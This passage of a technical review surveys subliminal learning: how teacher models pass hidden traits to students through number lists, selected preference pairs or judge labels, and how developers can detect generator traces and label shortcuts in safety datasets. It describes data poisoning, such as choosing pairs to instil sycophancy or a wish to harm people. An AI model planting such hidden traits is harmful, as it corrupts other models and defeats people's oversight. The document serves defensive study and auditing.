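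In symbols, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $L_T$ the loss that the teacher reduced, so the teacher's step is $\Delta\theta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument, which is that the student's first step has the form

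$$\delta\theta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. The resulting change in the teacher's loss, measured on the student, is approximately

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\delta\theta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2\le 0$$

The right-hand side is the negative of a square, so it can't be positive. The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, which is why lists of numbers can carry a preference for owls.

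A student can learn a teacher's change only if that change affects the outputs the student imitates. For example, a model with two parameters that outputs only their sum has $J=(1,1)$. If the teacher's parameters move by $(0.3, 0.1)$, its output rises by 0.4, and a student with $\eta=0.1$ moves by $(0.04, 0.04)$, partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher's parameters instead move by $(0.2, -0.2)$, its output stays the same and the student learns nothing.

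A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. The two factors then no longer combine into a square, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the direction of the student's step.

The theorem also covers only one training step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing a digit or a label.

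Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition 78% of the time, although the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the extra outputs equally well. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists.

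*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when the teacher takes many steps, a squared term like the one above remains, along with other terms. But in Zhang and Chen's experiments, students did worse once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most experiments with open language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

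$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with its usual system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The table gives the percentage of test answers that mentioned a wolf when the researchers kept, replaced or removed that prompt.

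| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT ..." | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

When students are tested with the same prompt they were trained with, the effect rises and falls with rank, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. When the test prompt is different, the answers hardly depend on rank, so the training probably changed those answers little. Using the same prompt in training and testing matters more than which prompt is used. Students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers.

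Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights. They attribute subliminal learning to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations that pushes its behaviour in one direction. The teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. A preference for an animal did not transfer if that animal's vector could not change the original model's stated preference.

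This account also explains why traits fail to pass between different models. A vector for "owl" changes the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to one model. In Blank and colleagues' tests, vectors from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers generated by a similarly prompted Qwen.

But calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is too strong. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need larger ones. When the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank, the trait passes at low ranks too. It also passes at high ranks and with full fine-tuning if the student gets many more distinct lists, up to a million. Kitkana and Arora's networks didn't use LoRA.

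*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides further evidence that the training method can hide the effect. Two Llama 3 models barely changed after ordinary LoRA training, even though the teacher's trait could be recovered from the data. The same models did pick up the trait when Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, or added 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt. A developer therefore can't conclude that a dataset is clean because a trait failed to transfer in one training run.

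### Related traits and opposite attitudes

A student may acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 traits from a category, such as colours, and measured how much the student's log-probability rose for each of the 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait rose more than the teacher's.

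That figure understates how precise the transfer is. If the gains were random, one of the 29 other traits would gain the most 96.7% of the time. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, more than seven times the rate expected by chance. In 508 of the other 678 cases, at least one of the traits that gained more was from the same group, such as a colour of similar hue.

Amjith and colleagues found that students can pick up a teacher's focus on a subject without its attitude towards that subject. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. But the teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 3% of answers when the teacher hated it and 65% when the teacher loved it. Someone testing for the teacher's exact trait can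 therefore miss a change in the student, or mistake greater attention to a subject for approval of it.

### Transfer between different base models

Ordinary text can carry a preference to a wider range of models than lists of numbers can. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) showing that traits can transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin to models from other families. Unlike lists of numbers, such text may contain faint clues in its meaning that any model can learn. Transfer across model families widens the risk, but it may work by a different mechanism from the one in the theorem.

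A dataset can also carry a trait when no teacher wrote it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with existing preference pairs and select those that agree with a prompted teacher. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$, a rejected response $y^-$ and a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, the score is

$$w=\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x,s)}{P(y^-\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P(y^-\mid x)}$$

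If the teacher's log ratio is 2.0 without the system prompt and 2.3 with it, $w$ is 0.3, which means the preferred response fits the trait slightly better than the rejected one, even if neither mentions it. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them. In one experiment, the student began to answer in Spanish even though the original pairs contained no Spanish.

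They explain this with an approximation in which a model's log-probability for a response is roughly the dot product of two vectors, one for the prompt and response and another for the system prompt. Most pairs of prompt and response then point very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student 0.02 units towards the behaviour, with random variation of 1 unit. Over 25,000 pairs, the push adds up to 500 units and the random variation to only about 158.

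Hu and colleagues confirmed that data selected using one model can affect models from other families. Using a small OLMo 2 model as the teacher, they chose 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to encourage either sycophancy or a wish to harm people. Training on these pairs with DPO increased the chosen trait compared with training on random pairs.

Developers also use models to filter safety data, but they usually remove a much smaller share. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top 25,000 of 740,000 raises the average by 2.2 standard deviations. Discarding the lowest eighth, about the share that Martin and Roger's filter removed, raises it by 0.24. Their filter also checked answers about harm, not agreement with an unrelated trait, so any accidental effect of this kind would probably be even smaller.

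### Traits in scores and preference labels

Safety classifiers and reward models often learn from a model's judgements, so their training more closely resembles experiments in which the biased model only judges. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A copy of the same base model, prompted to love an animal, supplied the preferences. The preferred list was the one whose probability rose most under the animal prompt, and the rejected list was the one whose probability rose least.

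After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than in a control. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. Imitation training on the preferred lists alone had an effect of only 0.9 points. The researchers calculated the labels from the judge's probabilities, rather than asking it which list it preferred, and subtracted those of a neutral judge. This isolates the trait far better than an ordinary labelling prompt would.

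Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed this subtraction. Their students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the reward for each list was the probability that a judge with a favorite animal assigned to it. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals and established transfer in 17 of 48 experiments. They did not detect transfer when the judge came from another model family.

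These effects were small. In one of the clearer cases, the odds of naming a sloth instead of a lemur ended about 18% higher with the sloth-loving judge than with the lemur-loving one, but the students' actual choices hardly changed. Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that these traits did show up in the students' answers.

### Safety classifiers and reward models

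The existing experiments on classifiers involve images. Kitkana and Arora's student learned from extra outputs, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have. Zhang and Chen tested a more realistic case, using networks that classified both digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a copy of the original network to imitate only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A very narrow network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, wider networks picked up less, and two convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none.

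No published experiment seems to have tested for subliminal learning in a reward model or in a safety classifier that reads text. It is therefore a conjecture that the effect extends from student chat models to these systems, and how likely this is depends on the base model and the training method.

The training objective is a strong reason for doubt. A student in the number experiments learns to write what its teacher wrote. A classifier like Martin and Roger's reads the generator's text but learns to produce only a 0 or a 1, so it imitates whichever model supplied the label. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million bits, whereas Martin and Roger's 46,623 labels can carry at most 46,623 bits, and the policy determines most of those. A classifier that also learns to write out a generator's reasons for each verdict would be more likely to pick up the generator's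 traits.

A shared base model would make transfer more likely, but only if the generator has changed since the two models diverged, because the theorem concerns that change. Martin and Roger trained a copy of Qwen3 on instructions that the original model had answered, so there was no new trait to pass on. A helpful-only model built from the classifier's base model would have a new trait, because it has learned to comply with harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama with data written by GPT-4o, so the base models differed. Training activation probes also leaves the language model's weights unchanged, which rules out the route that the theorem describes.

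Nief and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for classifiers with a fixed prompt. Such a classifier receives the same policy and instructions in training and in use, the condition in which their student models showed the strongest effects.

Traits seem more likely to reach a reward model through selected preference pairs than through lists of numbers. DPO and ordinary reward-model training both use the difference between two responses, and the effect Aden-Ali and colleagues found doesn't require a shared base model. But a reward model has a new output layer that its labeller lacks, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

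A direct test could use two versions of a generator, one of them prompted to favour a particular company. Both would write conversations unrelated to the company, with labels that people had checked. Researchers would then use each set of conversations to train two classifiers, one from the generator's base model and one from an unrelated base model, and compare how they judge requests that involve the company. Comparing classifiers that share a base model would cancel out any values they inherit from it. If the prompt changed only the classifier built on the generator's base model, subliminal learning would be the likely cause. If it changed both, the conversations probably contained clues that any model could learn.

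## Tests that find a generator's traces in a dataset

A developer with a finished dataset usually doesn't know what hidden traits to look for, unlike researchers who study traits they planted. Several tests can help. Some identify the model that wrote a text, others measure whether irrelevant features predict the label, and one recent method tries to describe a hidden trait in words.

### Naming the model that wrote a text

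Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an embedding model to identify which of five language models wrote a response. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and used 10,000 responses from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

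To find out where the clues are, Sun and colleagues altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
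| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is therefore enough to identify most responses. Accuracy stays above 90% even after paraphrasing or translation changes the words, so the models' responses must also differ in content. A developer who paraphrases a dataset to hide its generator will probably remove only some of the clues. Each classifier was trained on altered text, so the figures measure how much identifying information remained after the changes. A classifier trained on the original text might do worse on paraphrases.

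Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes much less difference. A classifier identified which of five temperature settings a model had used 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Generating a dataset at several temperatures is therefore unlikely to add much stylistic variety.

Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. They also trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, which reduced the accuracy of telling those two models apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both results are what one would expect if student models inherit their teachers' habits. A more direct test would apply a classifier trained on the teachers' text to the students'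 text.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that learns how likely a text is to come from each family of models. In the paper's tests, ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model. Those distilled models all learned to write text, though, which a safety classifier does not.

### What the author test can miss

A source classifier can only choose among the models in its training data, and it becomes less accurate when conditions change. ATLAS scored 74.3% on text from a new subject area and a new version of each model, 9 points better than the best alternative. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also cites earlier results in which attribution doesn't always carry over to other languages.

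Frontier models can now identify which company's model wrote a text without special training, but they do so reliably only for some companies. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 who had written individual stories, news articles and op-eds, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all the texts by the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the developers of these models trained them on Claude's output. If those reports are right, a dataset written half by Claude and half by Kimi K3 may vary less in style than one would expect from two different models.

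### How the differences arise

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, investigated why models are recognisable. They began with six public models, then trained their own on identical data, varying one setting at a time. All the models had only been pretrained.

| What differed between the models | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, data and training (six public models) | 16.7% | 85.0% |
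| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 39.9% |

Much of what makes a model recognisable seems to come from its training data, but even the random seed leaves a trace. Differences due to initial weights and data order shrank as training continued, but some remained after fine-tuning on a shared set of instructions.

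A trace can be statistically certain but tiny. On a test set of 10,000 texts, the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so the classifier's 39.9% is about 14 standard deviations above chance. Yet it names the correct author for only 6.6 more texts per 100 than guessing would. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when data and size are the same, the remaining differences are mostly in word frequency and are unlikely to cause significant practical problems.

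### Detecting model-written turns in a dialogue

The experiments so far used single responses or documents. In *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting*, Zhou and Rui (2026) built a detector that reads a dialogue round by round and judges whether the second speaker is a person or a language model.

Their dataset has over 30,000 dialogues between people and over 90,000 between two copies of a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B). To make the generated dialogues comparable to the human ones, they gave the models the topic and personas of a human dialogue, samples of human conversation and the usual number of turns. They also collected about 2,000 dialogues between a person and a model, mainly for testing. During training, they randomly dropped some of the first speaker's messages so that the detector would rely mostly on the second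 speaker's messages.

The detector was 98.1% accurate on text from GPT-4o. It scored 95.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 96.8% on DeepSeek-V3, though neither model had written any of the detector's training data. Accuracy was lower on shorter dialogues. The version trained on five-round dialogues scored 85.7% after one round, 93.3% after two and 98.3% after four. On long answers to questions in five subject areas, accuracy fell to between 78% and 93%.

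The high scores may depend partly on how researchers gathered the human dialogues, which come from three existing collections. In one of them, Persona-Chat, people could write at most 15 words per message. For safety data, a developer would also want a version of the test that focuses on the first speaker, since that is usually the simulated user.

### When a recognisable author matters

Recognisable traces of a generator harm a safety classifier only if they correlate with the label or if the generator's text replaces kinds of conversation that occur in real use.

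As with headings in preference pairs, how well a generator's style predicts the label depends on how much its frequency differs between the two labels. Suppose half the dialogues in a dataset are harmful and half are harmless, and one generator's style is unmistakable. If the generator wrote 40% of each half, a classifier that only checks for this style has an accuracy of 50%. If the generator wrote every harmful dialogue and people wrote all the harmless ones, the accuracy is 100%. A detector like Zhou and Rui's would give a generated dialogue the same score in either dataset, so a developer has to compare the scores with the labels to tell the two cases apart.

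Displacement doesn't show up in a source classifier's accuracy either, but a developer can use the coverage test described earlier for activation probes to look for missing kinds of conversation.

An author test can also miss differences between labels when the same generator wrote the dialogues for both. The generator may write differently when asked for a harmful dialogue, perhaps with longer messages or a particular opening. A test that predicts the label instead of the author can detect such differences.

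### Predicting the label from irrelevant features

One test is to train a simple classifier to predict the label from features that should carry no information about it, such as length, metadata or opening words. If the classifier does better than chance, the dataset contains a possible shortcut. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in its design for a small model that makes routine decisions about court documents and learns mostly from synthetic ones. The paper defines chance using a permutation baseline, which is the accuracy the same classifier reaches on randomly shuffled labels.

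Suppose a dataset contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless dialogues. The opening "I was wondering" occurs in 120 of the harmful dialogues and 35 of the harmless ones, while length and number of turns are unrelated to the label. The developer divides the dialogues into five groups, trains the simple classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set. If the classifier learns to flag the opening, it will correctly classify 120 harmful dialogues and 465 harmless ones, an accuracy of 58.5%.

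The developer then shuffles the 1,000 labels and repeats the whole procedure, say 999 times. The accuracy with shuffled labels will average about 50%, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ percentage points}$$

Only about 5% of the shuffled runs should exceed 52.6%. If $k$ of the 999 runs match or exceed the accuracy obtained with the real labels, the p-value is $(1+k)/1000$. Here $k$ will almost certainly be zero, which gives 0.001. The accuracy is only 58.5%, but 77% of the dialogues with this opening are harmful, so learning the opening would help a safety classifier predict the labels.

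Dialogues based on the same scenario should not be split between the training and test data. Otherwise the simple classifier may recognise a scenario from training and appear to have found a general pattern.

### Planted shortcuts

A test may find nothing because it is too weak. Antunes and colleagues therefore plant known shortcuts and check that the test detects them. In the example, the developer could add a distinctive opening word to 60% of the harmful dialogues and 40% of the harmless ones. A classifier that uses the word can reach 60% accuracy, far above the threshold of 52.6%. If the test misses the word, the test or its list of features is faulty.

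Planting weaker shortcuts shows how sensitive the test is. With 1,000 dialogues, it has an 80% chance of detecting a feature whose frequency differs by about 8 percentage points between the labels, which raises accuracy to about 53.9%. With as many dialogues as Martin and Roger's 46,623, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 points.

A test based on classifier accuracy can miss a rare phrase even if it occurs only in harmful dialogues. In a dataset of 1,000 dialogues, half of them harmful, a phrase that occurs in 10 harmful dialogues and no harmless ones raises accuracy only from 50% to 51%. Testing every phrase separately would find it, but would also produce false positives. Among 5,000 irrelevant phrases that each occur in 10 dialogues, about five would occur only in harmful ones by chance.

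Some features predict the label for good reasons, as many words do in data about high-stakes situations. Antunes and colleagues allow such a feature to predict a specific label, but add a conditional test. For example, a document that doesn't name the institution as a party to the case may really not concern the institution. Among documents that share this feature, the label must be predictable from the text but not from the metadata alone.

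The paper doesn't report how many shortcuts these checks caught, and it acknowledges that they can't certify that the data is realistic. A generated dataset may pass all of these checks because its harmful and harmless halves are unrealistic in the same way.

### How much a leak affects a classifier

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, distinguish true from false statements in benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, a classifier using these features identified the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The features separated true from false answers best on HaluEval QA, where a model wrote the false answers (AUROC 0.973). The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

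The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak in TruthfulQA, leaving 476 of 790, and trained nine classifiers on both versions. On new questions with the usual cues reversed, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% when trained on the full set and 45.0% when trained on the cleaned one. Four others also improved significantly. But on questions with naturally written answers, none of the nine classifiers' scores differed significantly between the two versions. Each test had 131 questions, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

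Namjoo and colleagues also warn that a low score in their audit does not mean a dataset is free of leaks. The audit covers only the features on the list, and its word lists are in English.

A developer can look for shortcuts without listing them in advance by leaving one data source out of training at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with classifiers of malicious prompts trained on several datasets. Of the 50 most important internal features in one classifier, 14 (28%) were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, though the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on how strictly a shortcut is defined. The same procedure would work with generators, by training on data from all but one and testing on data from the one left out. It can't reveal a shortcut that all the generators share.

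Careful construction can prevent many leaks. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, so nearly all the surface features match. If a leak is already in the data, counterfactual pairs can show whether a trained model relies on it, and null-space projection can sometimes remove its effect.

### Putting a hidden trait into words

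None of these tests would find a trait passed on through lists of numbers, such as a love of owls, because no single feature reveals it. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would explain the data.

Suppose that a teacher model wrote its answers under a hidden prompt $s^*$. For any other prompt $s$, the average loss of the same model on those answers is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=H\big(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

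The first term is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how far the probabilities under $s$ are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when $s=s^*$. So with enough unfiltered data, no prompt can fit better than the one the teacher had.

Searching through all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replaces the system prompt and need not correspond to any words, to reduce the loss. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words, one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, SALVE tries 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeps the four with the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

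Hu and colleagues tested this on lists of numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words, succeeded in 17. Seven other kinds of prompt search never succeeded. Some of them found gibberish strings that fitted the data almost as well, which shows that a prompt can fit the data closely without revealing the trait.

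The method also worked on preference pairs selected to encourage sycophancy or a wish to harm people. For almost all the models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually let a model auditor guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs were nearly always generic, so false alarms seem rare.

However, recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbs in one recovered from the sycophancy data. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effects in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets they had built to carry a trait, but in ordinary safety data the strongest effect is likely to be the subject matter. A prompt recovered from Martin and Roger's dialogues, for example, might describe an assistant that discusses computer security but leave out a faint preference for one company.
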